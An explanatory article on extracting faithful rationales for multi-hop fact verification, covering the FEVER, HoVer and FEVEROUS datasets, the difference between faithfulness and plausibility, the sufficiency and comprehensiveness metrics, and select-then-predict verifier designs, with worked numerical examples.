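# Faithful Rationale Extraction for Multi-Hop Fact Verification

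## What is multi-hop fact verification, and what is a rationale?

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether written evidence supports or refutes a statement, called the *claim*. Journalists do it by hand, and researchers in natural language processing build systems to automate it, mostly to counter misinformation. The *verifier* is the part of such a system that makes the decision. It takes the claim and several *pieces of evidence*, each a sentence or a table cell, and gives a *verdict* such as "supported" or "refuted". Verification is *multi-hop* when the verifier has to combine two or more pieces of evidence to reach a verdict.

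A *rationale* is a subset of the input that a person or a method offers as the basis of the verdict. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed professional fact-checkers about automated tools and found that they want explanations that trace the model's reasoning path, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and gaps. A rationale can meet the need for specific evidence if it is faithful, meaning that the verifier relied on it.

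### One claim from start to finish

Si, Zhu and Zhou (2022), in *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning*, illustrate the task with a claim about a runner. According to the claim, an Olympic athlete named May Wafic Sardouk competed for Lebanon at the 1988 Summer Olympics in Seoul, Korea, and finished sixth in Heat 4. The evidence is five sentences and a table, all from Wikipedia:

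- Sardouk, born in 1963, is a Lebanese Olympic athlete (from Sardouk's own page).
- "She" represented Lebanon in Seoul in 1988 (same page).
- Sardouk and Nancy Khalaf were the only women among Lebanon's 21 participants (same page).
- Seoul is the capital of South Korea (from the page on Seoul).
- The 1988 Games ran from 17 September to 2 October in Seoul, South Korea (from the page on the Games).
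- A results table for Heat 4, with Diane Dixon of the United States first in 52.45 seconds and Sardouk sixth in 1:00.01 (Sardouk's page again).

Checking the claim takes several steps. The first sentence ties the full name to a Lebanese Olympian. The second refers to her only as "she", so the reader can't use it without the first. The sentence from the Seoul page supplies the link to Korea, which the first two don't mention. None of the three sentences covers the heat, so the reader also needs two cells of the table, presumably the ones with Sardouk's name and rank. Together, the three sentences and two cells support the claim.

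The five pieces are the *human-marked rationale*, the evidence that annotators identified as necessary for judging the claim. Everything else in the bundle is a *distractor*, which resembles the claim but isn't needed to judge it. The sentence about Nancy Khalaf and Diane Dixon's cells are clearly distractors. The sentence about the dates of the Games is less clear, because it also places Seoul in South Korea and so could replace the sentence from the Seoul page. Comparing a verifier's choices with the human marks would count that substitution as a mistake, even though it is valid.

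### Retrieval and verification

A complete system starts with a claim and a very large collection of text, such as all of Wikipedia. The first stage, *retrieval*, narrows the collection to a handful of candidate pieces. The second stage, *verification*, uses those candidates to reach a verdict on the claim.

The baseline system in *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows the two stages. It matched names in the claim to Wikipedia articles, added pages from a word-overlap search to reach five, and took the five best sentences and three best tables from them. One model then picked out relevant table cells, and another gave the verdict. The system found a complete set of evidence for under 30% of claims, and for 18% it both found a complete set and gave the right verdict.

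Retrieval is especially hard for multi-hop claims because the article needed for a later hop may share few words with the claim. In *HoVer*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) ran a word-overlap search and kept the top hundred articles. Those hundred included every necessary article for 80% of claims that draw on two articles, 39% of those that draw on three, and 16% of those that draw on four.

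Rationale extraction belongs to the verification stage. To study it separately from retrieval, researchers usually give the verifier a fixed set of evidence. Si and colleagues kept each claim's human-marked rationale and added retrieved distractors until there were 20 pieces. *Denoising Rationalization for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Multi-granular Explainer* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used smaller sets of five or ten pieces, depending on the dataset. When the set always contains the human-marked rationale, retrieval cannot fail, so accuracy is measured on an easier task than open search.

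The distractors are still difficult because they come from the kind of search a real system would run. One claim in the 2024 paper is about a plant genus that shares its name with a gulf, and some wetlands on that gulf. The claim doesn't name the genus, which is Carpentaria. One distractor is a sentence that places a group of islands in the Gulf of Carpentaria. It contains the name that links the parts of the claim, but has no information about the plant or the wetlands.

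### Two meanings of "rationale"

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, defines a rationale as a snippet that supports an output. This definition does not specify who chooses the snippet, and the literature uses the word both for text that annotators marked and for text that a model relied on. Si and colleagues, for instance, describe rationales as the part of the input whose removal makes performance drop sharply, but in a footnote equate them with the "true evidence" for the claim. The text a model relied on matches the true evidence only if the model verifies claims the way the annotators did, which is in doubt. DeYoung and colleagues point out that agreement with human marks does not show that the model used the marked text.

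The rationales that people mark are also less definite than they look, because a claim can have several good rationales. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) gives the example of the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. Two consecutive sentences in the evidence are each enough to support it. The first states that Crawford married four times, and the second states that three of the marriages ended in divorce and the last with the husband's death.

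Annotators disagree more about evidence than about verdicts. In the study by Aly and colleagues, pairs of annotators marked identical evidence for only 42% of claims. On those claims, their agreement on the verdict was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.65 overall. Most of the disagreement over verdicts therefore seems to have come from choosing different evidence. A human-marked rationale is best treated as one defensible answer, not necessarily the only one.

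### The datasets

Most research on this subject draws on six datasets. They differ in ways that affect what a result on them means.

FEVER is the oldest and largest of these datasets. To build it, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write claims from Wikipedia sentences and then alter them, for example by negating them or swapping one entity for another. Other annotators judged each claim and recorded the sentences that justified their judgement. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it requires one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that identifies that county as the most populous.

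Only 16.82% of FEVER's claims require several sentences of evidence, and 12.15% require evidence from several pages. Multi-hop claims are even rarer in the ERASER benchmark's version of FEVER. Glockner and colleagues count 96,702 of its 97,957 training claims as needing a single hop, so a rationale method can do very well on it without combining pieces of evidence.

Jiang and colleagues built HoVer to be harder. They had crowd-workers turn question-answer pairs from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, into claims that each draw on two Wikipedia articles. Workers then lengthened many of the claims by replacing a name with a description from a further article. One original claim says that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion in a NASCAR series. The three-hop version replaces "Patrick Carpentier" with the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, and a four-hop version replaces "Ford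 Fusion" with the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives. The number of hops here is the number of articles, so the Sardouk claim has only two hops, although its rationale has five pieces.

FEVEROUS, the source of the Sardouk claim, adds tables. Annotators wrote each claim from a highlighted passage or table in Wikipedia, and different annotators searched Wikipedia's articles for evidence. They could record up to three sets of evidence per claim, each enough on its own for the verdict.

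Two datasets use real political claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. LIAR-PLUS, from 2018, pairs claims with summaries that its makers extracted automatically from PolitiFact's articles. Annotators did not mark its evidence sentences, as Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues observe in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020). Later papers nonetheless report agreement with "annotated" rationales on LIAR-PLUS, apparently treating the summary sentences as the marks. To provide these marks, Ostrowski and colleagues made PolitiHop, a small dataset of 500 claims with sets of evidence sentences that annotators picked from the PolitiFact article. The evidence is unusual because a fact-checker wrote the article to argue for a verdict, so some of its sentences come close to stating the answer.

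In *EX-FEVER* (2023), annotators wrote claims that span two or three hyperlinked Wikipedia pages, then explained each verdict in their own words instead of marking sentences.

| Dataset | Claims | Origin of the claims | Evidence per claim | What annotators provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Thorne and colleagues) | 185,445 | Altered Wikipedia sentences | Mostly one sentence | Evidence sentences |
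| HoVer (Jiang and colleagues) | 26,171 | Rewritten question-answer pairs | Two to four articles | Supporting sentences |
| FEVEROUS (Aly and colleagues) | 87,026 | Wikipedia passages and tables | On average 1.4 sentences and 3.3 cells | Evidence sentences and table cells |
| LIAR-PLUS | About 12,800 | PolitiFact | No count of hops | No marks; automatic summaries instead |
| PolitiHop (Ostrowski and colleagues) | 500 | PolitiFact | On average 2.6 to 2.9 sentences per set | Sets of evidence sentences |
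| *EX-FEVER* | 61,265 | Linked Wikipedia pages | Two or three pages | Prose explanations |

### Claims without enough information

Fact-verification datasets often have a third label, "not enough information". FEVER's annotators used it when nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. No particular sentence can justify this verdict, because it is based on failing to find evidence anywhere in the collection. Thorne and colleagues therefore recorded no evidence for these claims in FEVER.

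For FEVEROUS claims labelled "not enough information", Aly and colleagues asked annotators for the most relevant evidence they could find. This evidence does not settle the claims, which make up only 5% of the dataset. Si and colleagues removed claims with this label from their experiments, saying that the label has no gold-standard rationales. The ERASER version of FEVER also keeps only supported and refuted claims.

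The border between "refuted" and "not enough information" depends partly on convention. For example, a claim might say that Shakira is Canadian, while a sentence in the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer. FEVER's guidelines called for "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships. The FEVEROUS guidelines called for "refuted", since a reader who knew the sentence would feel misled by the claim. Annotators would therefore mark the sentence as a rationale under the FEVEROUS guidelines but not under FEVER's.

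Jiang and colleagues found that annotators applied the distinction inconsistently to long claims, with a new annotator matching the majority label only 63% of the time. They merged the two labels into "not supported", which raised the match rate to 90%. Ostrowski and colleagues dropped the third label from PolitiHop because it was rare and annotators disagreed about it.

Most work on rationales therefore concerns claims that the available evidence can settle. Much less work addresses how a verifier should show its basis for "I cannot tell", although the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to be shown, among other things, where the evidence had gaps.

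### Kinds of explanation

Extracting a rationale means selecting part of the input. The alternative is to write a new explanation. *EX-FEVER* argues for writing because extracted sentences can include irrelevant detail and pronouns that are unclear out of context. The "she" in the Sardouk evidence is an example. A written explanation can also name the point of conflict, for instance that an album came out in November, not December as claimed.

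An advantage of selecting sentences from the verifier's input is that an experimenter can delete them, or delete everything else, and run the verifier again to see whether the verdict changes. This test isn't possible with prose written after the verdict, because that prose was never part of the input.

Selection methods also differ in when they make the selection. A *post hoc explanation* is computed for a verifier that has already been trained. In the Sardouk case, the verifier would receive the whole bundle and give its verdict, and a separate procedure would then estimate how much each piece had mattered. LIME, a widely used post hoc procedure, makes many altered copies of the input, collects the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results.

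Other verifiers first select evidence, such as three sentences and two table cells, and base the verdict on that evidence alone, so readers can see what the verdict rests on. Glockner and colleagues call such models "faithful by design", but note that selecting a whole sentence doesn't show which words in it mattered.

### Why the evidence behind a verdict matters

A verifier can reach the right verdict from the wrong evidence. Suppose it ignores the table and calls the Sardouk claim "supported" because one sentence mentions Lebanon, Seoul and 1988. The verdict is correct, but if "sixth" in the claim were changed to "fifth", the verifier would still call it supported and would be wrong. Accuracy on the original claim would not reveal this problem, but a faithful rationale would, because it would contain no table cells.

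Models can label claims correctly without the right evidence. Jiang and colleagues report that a 2020 model given HoVer's claims and no evidence labelled 63.7% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The first FEVER baseline, in 2018, labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.87% when Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence for the supported and refuted claims.

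That 19-point gap is a rough guide at best. Some of the evidence counted as wrong was probably sound, since FEVER's ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the sentences that expert annotators found without a time limit. The test also covers only which sentences the system retrieved, and a verifier can be given all the right sentences and still base its verdict on something else.

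## What makes a rationale faithful, and how is that measured?

Readers need to ask both whether a rationale makes sense and whether the verifier used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

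An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people wrote and then "explains" a separate model's decisions. Its output will sound sensible, but nothing ties it to that model. They think this combination may be the worst case. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a sensible explanation attached, may take the explanation for the model's real grounds. A faithful explanation can also be useful even when it is implausible. If a verifier relies on a stray date, a faithful rationale consists of that date, which is absurd as an argument but is what a developer needs to see.

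Two of their rules for experimenters follow from the distinction. People should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A test of faithfulness also should not rely on human-provided correct answers, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

### Why agreement with human marks measures plausibility

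The second rule excludes three scores that papers on rationales often report. *Precision* (P) is the share of selected pieces that annotators marked. *Recall* (R) is the share of marked pieces that the method selected. *F1* combines them as 2PR/(P + R). If a method selects four of the five pieces marked for the Sardouk claim, plus the unmarked sentence about the dates of the Games, it scores 0.8 on all three.

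None of these formulas uses the verifier's output, so an experimenter could compute all three without running the verifier. A selector that had learned to imitate annotators would get the same F1 whichever verifier it was supposed to explain, and a faithful rationale for a wrong verdict may well score badly. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human annotations as a measure of plausibility.

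Comparing a rationale with one set of human annotations measures only indirectly whether the rationale would convince people. When members of DeYoung's team annotated 24 FEVER documents, their average F1 against the existing annotations was 0.87. Above that level, small differences between methods probably mean little.

### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't check an explanation against a model's true reasoning, so they test for properties that they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions behind these tests.

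**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. If it holds, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Researchers used this argument against attention weights, which show how heavily a model draws on each word, by training one model to match another's predictions while giving different explanations. The assumption looks too strong for fact verification. Two verifiers could each use a different sentence to support the claim about Joan Crawford's four marriages, and they would agree whenever the evidence contained both sentences.

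**The prediction assumption** is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should then stay the same when a harmless change to the input doesn't affect the decision. This is hard to test on text because words can't change by tiny amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can. For example, changing just one word in the Sardouk claim, "sixth" to "fifth", should reverse the verdict.

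**The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies *erasure* tests, in which deleting the parts an explanation ranks highest should change the decision and deleting the lowest-ranked parts should not. Independence poorly describes multi-hop evidence, as the unexplained "she" in the Sardouk evidence shows. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deleting or keeping a whole set of pieces at once, but methods that score each piece separately still have it.

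Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Critics had been refuting explanation methods by finding counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a counterexample can always be found, because an explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so it must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful on one group of similar inputs but not on others. They left the exact criteria to later work. Numerical scores make such comparisons possible, but they don't determine what score is good enough for a fact-checker to rely on.

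### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most widely used scores come from the ERASER benchmark, where DeYoung and colleagues turned erasure into two formulas. Let *x* be the full input, *r* the rationale, and *x∖r* the input without the rationale. Let *m* be the verifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, in the verdict it gave on the full input. Then:

sufficiency = *m(x)* − *m(r)*

comprehensiveness = *m(x)* − *m(x∖r)*

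Every term is the probability the verifier assigns to its original verdict. If that verdict was "supported", all the terms use the probability of "supported", even if the verifier would predict "refuted" on the reduced input.

*Sufficiency* is the drop in confidence when the verifier receives only the rationale, so a smaller value is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the rationale is removed, so a larger value is better. Either can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the verifier became more confident without the rationale, which suggests that its prediction wasn't based on the rationale.

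DeYoung's "sufficiency" score confusingly rises as the rationale becomes less sufficient, and some papers reverse the scale. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses *m(r)* − *m(x)*, so higher is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) subtracts the drop from 1 and counts negative drops as zero, so a perfect rationale scores 1. Readers have to check the formula before comparing scores across papers, because 0.02 is excellent under DeYoung's definition but very poor under Carton's.

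Both scores also depend on the verifier's confidence on the full input. Comprehensiveness can't exceed that confidence, as Hsia and colleagues point out, so a verifier with a confidence of 0.6 can't score 0.7, however good the rationale. The scores also depend on the verifier's confidence on an empty input. Carton and colleagues correct for this by dividing comprehensiveness by the drop in confidence from the full input to an empty one, and they rescale sufficiency to match. Before the correction, removing the marked evidence on FEVER changed their model's confidence more for refuted claims than for supported ones. The correction closed this gap, which suggests that the model tended to predict "supported" by default.

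Their main finding is that human-marked rationales often do badly on these tests. One FEVER claim gives 1997 as the release year of the album *No Way Out*. The annotators marked the sentence "It was released on July 1, 1997", but not the sentence before it, which names the album. With only the marked text, the model's confidence fell sharply, and the rationale scored 0.005 on Carton's scale, where 1 is best. The marked sentence was probably enough for annotators because they had just read the one before it.

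Many explanation methods score every word instead of selecting a set. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring words as the rationale. They either take as many words as annotators marked on average, or take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. They also report results for randomly ranked words, which is an essential comparison. On FEVER, ranking by attention gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random ranking.

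These scores and human marks can rank methods differently. On film reviews, attention matched the marks more closely than LIME did, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness. Both formulas remain in use. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, reports them alongside "soft" versions that alter each word according to its weight instead of deleting some and keeping the rest.

### An example with four pieces of evidence

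Suppose the claim is that the architect of a town hall was born in Norway. Piece A names the architect, and piece B gives Norway as the birthplace of the person with that name. The verifier also receives pieces C and D. The numbers in this example are invented.

In one version, C and D are distractors about the hall's clock tower. In the other, they establish the claim by a second route: the same architect designed the town's library (C), and the library's architect was born in Norway (D). The verifier's confidence in "supported" is as follows.

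| What the verifier sees | C and D are distractors | C with D also settles the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the rationale is {A, B} and C and D are distractors, its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 and its comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Both are close to ideal, since 0.50 is what guessing between two labels would give.

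When C and D offer a second route, sufficiency is still 0.02, but comprehensiveness falls to 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03. The rationale is as good an argument as before, and only the evidence outside it has changed. The score may be low because the verifier uses both routes, or because it uses only C and D and falls back on A and B when it has nothing else. These deletions don't distinguish between the two explanations.

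Scoring pieces one at a time fails when they work jointly. A alone gives a confidence of 0.55, only 0.05 more than two distractors, but adding B raises it by another 0.38. A method that scores each piece alone would rank A barely above the distractors, although the verdict depends on it.

Deleting one piece of evidence at a time works better when only one route supports the claim, because nothing connects B to the town hall once A is gone. It fails when there are two routes, because deleting A leaves C and D to support the claim, and deleting C leaves A and B, so every piece appears to contribute almost nothing.

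Carton and colleagues tested human-marked rationales for dependence between their parts and for redundancy by deleting random words and tracking how the scores changed. A rationale whose parts depend on one another should fail after a few deletions, while a redundant one should withstand more. They found more dependence and less redundancy in FEVER and two other tasks that pair a text with a question or statement than in tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review.

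When there are two routes, comprehensiveness can also favour a useless rationale. Suppose one sentence from each route helps no more than A alone, so {A, C} and {B, D} each give 0.55. The comprehensiveness of {A, C} is then 0.40, against 0.03 for {A, B}, because deleting A and C breaks both routes. But nobody could check the claim from A and C, which don't mention where the architect was born. Sufficiency gives the opposite ranking, with a drop of 0.40 for {A, C} and 0.02 for {A, B}.

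Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can happen even in a model whose score never falls when it receives more of the input. They conclude that "faithful" is incompletely specified. Calling a rationale faithful can mean that the verdict depends on the selected pieces of input or that those pieces are enough for the verdict, and the right test depends on which meaning the user needs. On that view, a fact-checker confirming a verdict would care most about sufficiency, while a developer looking for everything that influenced the verifier would care more about comprehensiveness.

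Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They added the condition that what the model did with the highlighted text should match what readers will assume it did.

### Keeping the verdict and staying close to it

Some measures depend only on whether the verdict changes. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, keep only the highest-ranked words and record 1 if the verdict stays the same and 0 if it changes. They average this over many cut-off points and call the result sufficiency, with higher values better. Their comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which removing those words changes the verdict. These scores are easy to interpret but coarse, since a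 fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.51 counts as no change.

A related measure is the fraction of the important words that an experimenter must delete to flip the verdict. A smaller fraction is better. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanations that score best on this measure may score worst on sufficiency.

Other measures, usually called *fidelity*, compare the verifier's whole output on the rationale with its whole output on the full input. The 2022 paper by Si and colleagues uses cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities. *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification* (Si, Zhu and Zhou, 2023) uses the straight-line distance between the two sets of *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Lower is better for both. The term "fidelity"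 is ambiguous, because Carton and colleagues use it as a joint name for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Distance differs from sufficiency in two ways that can change a ranking. First, distance ignores whether confidence rises or falls. If the rationale alone raised the confidence from 0.95 to 0.99, sufficiency would be −0.04, better than a perfect match, but the rise would still count as an error in the distance. Second, distance is measured in logits, which magnify differences near certainty. The step from 0.95 to 0.99 is about ten times as large in logits as the step from 0.50 to 0.54.

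The table gives these measures for the version of the example in which C and D are distractors, assuming two labels with logits centred on zero. The target for cross-entropy is the model's output on the full input.

| Measure | Used by | {A, B} | {C, D} | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: drop in confidence | DeYoung and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.45 | Lower |
| Sufficiency: sign reversed | Hsia and colleagues | −0.02 | −0.45 | Higher |
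| Sufficiency: 1 minus the drop | Carton and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.55 | Higher |
| Verdict kept | Sun and colleagues | 1 | Tie between labels | Higher |
| Fidelity: cross-entropy | Si and colleagues, 2022 | 0.20 | 0.69 | Lower |
| Fidelity: distance between logits | Si and colleagues, 2023 | 0.25 | 2.08 | Lower |

All six favour {A, B}, but only the first three are simple conversions of one another. Even a perfect match would have a cross-entropy of about 0.20 here, so the cross-entropy's distance from zero overstates the mismatch.

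In another variant, *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) retrains the model on the rationales alone, or on inputs without them, and reports the change in accuracy. This shows whether the rationale contains enough information for a model to learn the task. It is weaker evidence about what the original verifier used, because the retrained model may use different cues.

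### Guessing the verdict from the rationale

*Simulatability* is how well a reader can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the output, then predicts what the model will do with an altered input, such as the Sardouk claim with "sixth" changed to "fifth".

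The usual score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Sun and colleagues replace the human reader with a trained model, which makes it practical to test many explanation methods. What the score measures depends on what the reader has to guess. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) uses the correct labels as the target, because the outputs of its deliberately disrupted models were often impossible to predict. Guessing the correct label tests whether the rationale points to the right answer, which may not be the answer the model gave.

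Researchers disagree about which property simulatability measures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes it as a special case of faithfulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a measure of usefulness that faithfulness scores don't capture. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) asked people to classify texts from the rationales alone to test plausibility.

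Usefulness seems the best description, because an unfaithful explanation can help people too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn when to trust it, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with its answers.

Readers can also predict many outputs without any explanation by doing the task themselves. Poché and colleagues used language models as readers and tested them on samples in which half of the original model's outputs were wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the label names, the readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations usually raised the scores only slightly.

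## Can a verifier be built to use only the evidence it shows?

Deleting evidence and rerunning a verifier gives only an estimate of what the verifier relied on. Some researchers avoid the need for this estimate by building the verifier in two parts. In an *extract-then-predict model*, a selector reads the claim and all the evidence and picks out a rationale, and a predictor gives the verdict from the claim and that rationale alone. For the Sardouk claim, a good selector would drop the sentence about Nancy Khalaf, so the predictor would never receive it.

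Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this design's advantage "certification of exclusion", meaning that input the selector leaves out cannot contribute to the predictor's output. Because of this guarantee, DeYoung and colleagues treat such models as faithful by construction and do not compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for them.

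The guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads all the evidence, so what it leaves out can still affect what it keeps. The guarantee also doesn't show how the predictor used the rationale. The predictor also sees the claim, so it might judge the claim by its wording and ignore the rationale.

The two parts also have to be separate. BERT, a 2018 language model that became a common base for verifiers, computes its representation of each word from all the words around it. If BERT processes the full input and the model drops sentences afterwards, the representations of the remaining sentences already contain information from the dropped ones. The predictor therefore has to process only the selected text, or block the other sentences at every layer.

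### Learning to select from verdicts alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together without any human-marked rationales. Their main task was to predict the star ratings that beer reviewers gave for appearance, smell and palate. Training repeats these steps:

1. The selector gives each word a probability of being kept, then draws a selection at random from those probabilities.
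2. The predictor estimates the rating from the kept words.
3. The training procedure computes a cost, which is the squared error of the rating + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped words). The last term favours phrases over scattered words.
4. The procedure adjusts both parts to lower the expected cost.

Adjusting the selector is the hard part because each word is either kept or dropped, so a selection can't be changed slightly to calculate a gradient. Lei and colleagues used a method similar to the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE. It samples a few selections for each review and shifts probability away from those with higher loss. The gradient estimates are noisy because a few samples represent a huge number of possible selections, and even 20 pieces of evidence have more than a million subsets.

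The method worked well on beer reviews. For appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model that selected about as many. But when Jain and colleagues rebuilt the model with BERT in 2020, its F1 on one sentiment dataset ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across five random starting points. The rebuilt model also tended to keep either none of the text or all of it, and keeping all of it satisfies the guarantee without explaining anything.

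A *mask* can replace random trial and error. It is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each word or sentence the model keeps, and training can adjust them gradually. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) introduces a probability distribution for masks that can produce exact zeros and ones but still has gradients usable for training. The exact zeros matter because a sentence with a mask value of 0.1 still partly reaches the predictor. The paper's training objective also lets the experimenter specify how much text to extract. Training remained fragile, though. In Jain's comparison, a version of this model scored between 0.18 and 0.78 on sorting news articles by topic.

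Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, worked on the length of the rationale. Their starting point is a principle from information theory: the rationale *Z* should contain little information about the input *X* but much about the answer *Y*. Formally, the aim is to minimise *I(X, Z)* − β*I(Z, Y)*, where *I* is the information two quantities share and β sets the balance. These quantities are hard to compute, so the model minimises a substitute:

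prediction loss + β × Σⱼ KL(θⱼ ‖ π)

Here θⱼ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence *j*, and π is the share of sentences that the experimenter wants to keep. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far θⱼ is from π. With π at 0.2, the setting for FEVER, the penalty is zero for a probability of 0.2, about 0.15 for 0.02, and about 1.15 for 0.9. Keeping a sentence with confidence therefore adds a large penalty, which is worthwhile only if the sentence improves the prediction enough.

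On FEVER, the model's verdict F1 was 84.7, compared with 83.1 for a version with an ordinary length penalty and 89.5 for BERT given the full text. When Paranjape and colleagues added human annotations for a quarter of the training examples, the score rose to 88.8. The rationale made some errors easy to understand. For example, the model accepted the claim that "unforced" labour is a reason for human trafficking, probably because the evidence mentions forced labour.

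The fixed share suits multi-hop claims poorly. Once trained, the model always keeps the top-scoring 20% of sentences. From a set of 20 pieces, it would keep four, one fewer than the Sardouk claim needs. A larger share would make room for the fifth piece but add unneeded sentences to the rationales of simpler claims.

### Training the two parts separately

DeYoung and colleagues avoided joint training by using a pipeline. They trained a selector to find the sentences that annotators had marked, and separately trained a predictor on the marked sentences. At test time the predictor still sees only the sentences the selector picks. With BERT in both roles, the pipeline scored 87.7 on FEVER verdicts. But the selector has learned to imitate annotators, so its choices reflect what people find relevant rather than what helps the predictor reach a verdict. The predictor was also trained only on correct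 rationales, so it never encountered the selector's mistakes during training.

Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, separates the extractor from the predictor without using human-marked rationales. A first model learns the task from the full text. A scoring method, such as attention, then ranks the words by their importance to that model. The rationale is either the top-ranked words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. Finally, a new predictor learns the task from these rationales alone.

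The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the rationale explains the new predictor, which is only ever given the extracted text. FRESH lost little accuracy on film reviews, scoring 0.94 with 30% of the text compared with 0.95 for the full text. It lost more on short sentiment sentences, scoring 0.81 with 20% of the text compared with 0.90. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain why a passage was selected or how the predictor used it. The method also can't explain an existing verifier, since it replaces that verifier with a new one.

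### Judging each sentence on its own

Glockner and colleagues use a single network to select the evidence and give the verdict. It judges the claim once with each sentence of the document, and once with no sentence at all. For each of these candidates *i*, the network produces a logit for "supported" and one for "refuted". The larger logit is the candidate's confidence, *cᵢ*. Training converts the confidences into weights that add up to 1, and minimises a weighted sum of losses:

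*wᵢ* = exp(*cᵢ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*cⱼ*/τ)

total loss = Σᵢ *wᵢlᵢ*

The loss *lᵢ* is small when candidate *i* gives the correct verdict with high probability. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights spread. After training, the candidate with the largest weight becomes the rationale, and its verdict becomes the model's verdict.

An invented example shows why this teaches the network to select sentences. Suppose the correct verdict is "supported", and a useful sentence has logits of 4 for "supported" and 1 for "refuted". One distractor has logits of 1 for both verdicts and another has 0 for both, so neither favours a verdict. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The useful sentence has a loss of 0.05 and each distractor has a loss of 0.69, so the weighted total is 0.09, compared with 0.48 under equal weights. The network can't make distractors predict the verdict reliably, so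 the easiest way to reduce the total is to lower their confidence. Lowering every sentence's confidence at once wouldn't help, because the weights must add up to 1. Raising τ to 4 would spread the weights to 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20, so more candidates would keep a substantial weight.

This design gives a stronger guarantee than a separate selector. Each candidate's score depends only on the claim and that candidate, so deleting all the unselected sentences would change neither the selected candidate nor the verdict. An unselected sentence could have affected the verdict only if its confidence had been high enough for it to be selected instead.

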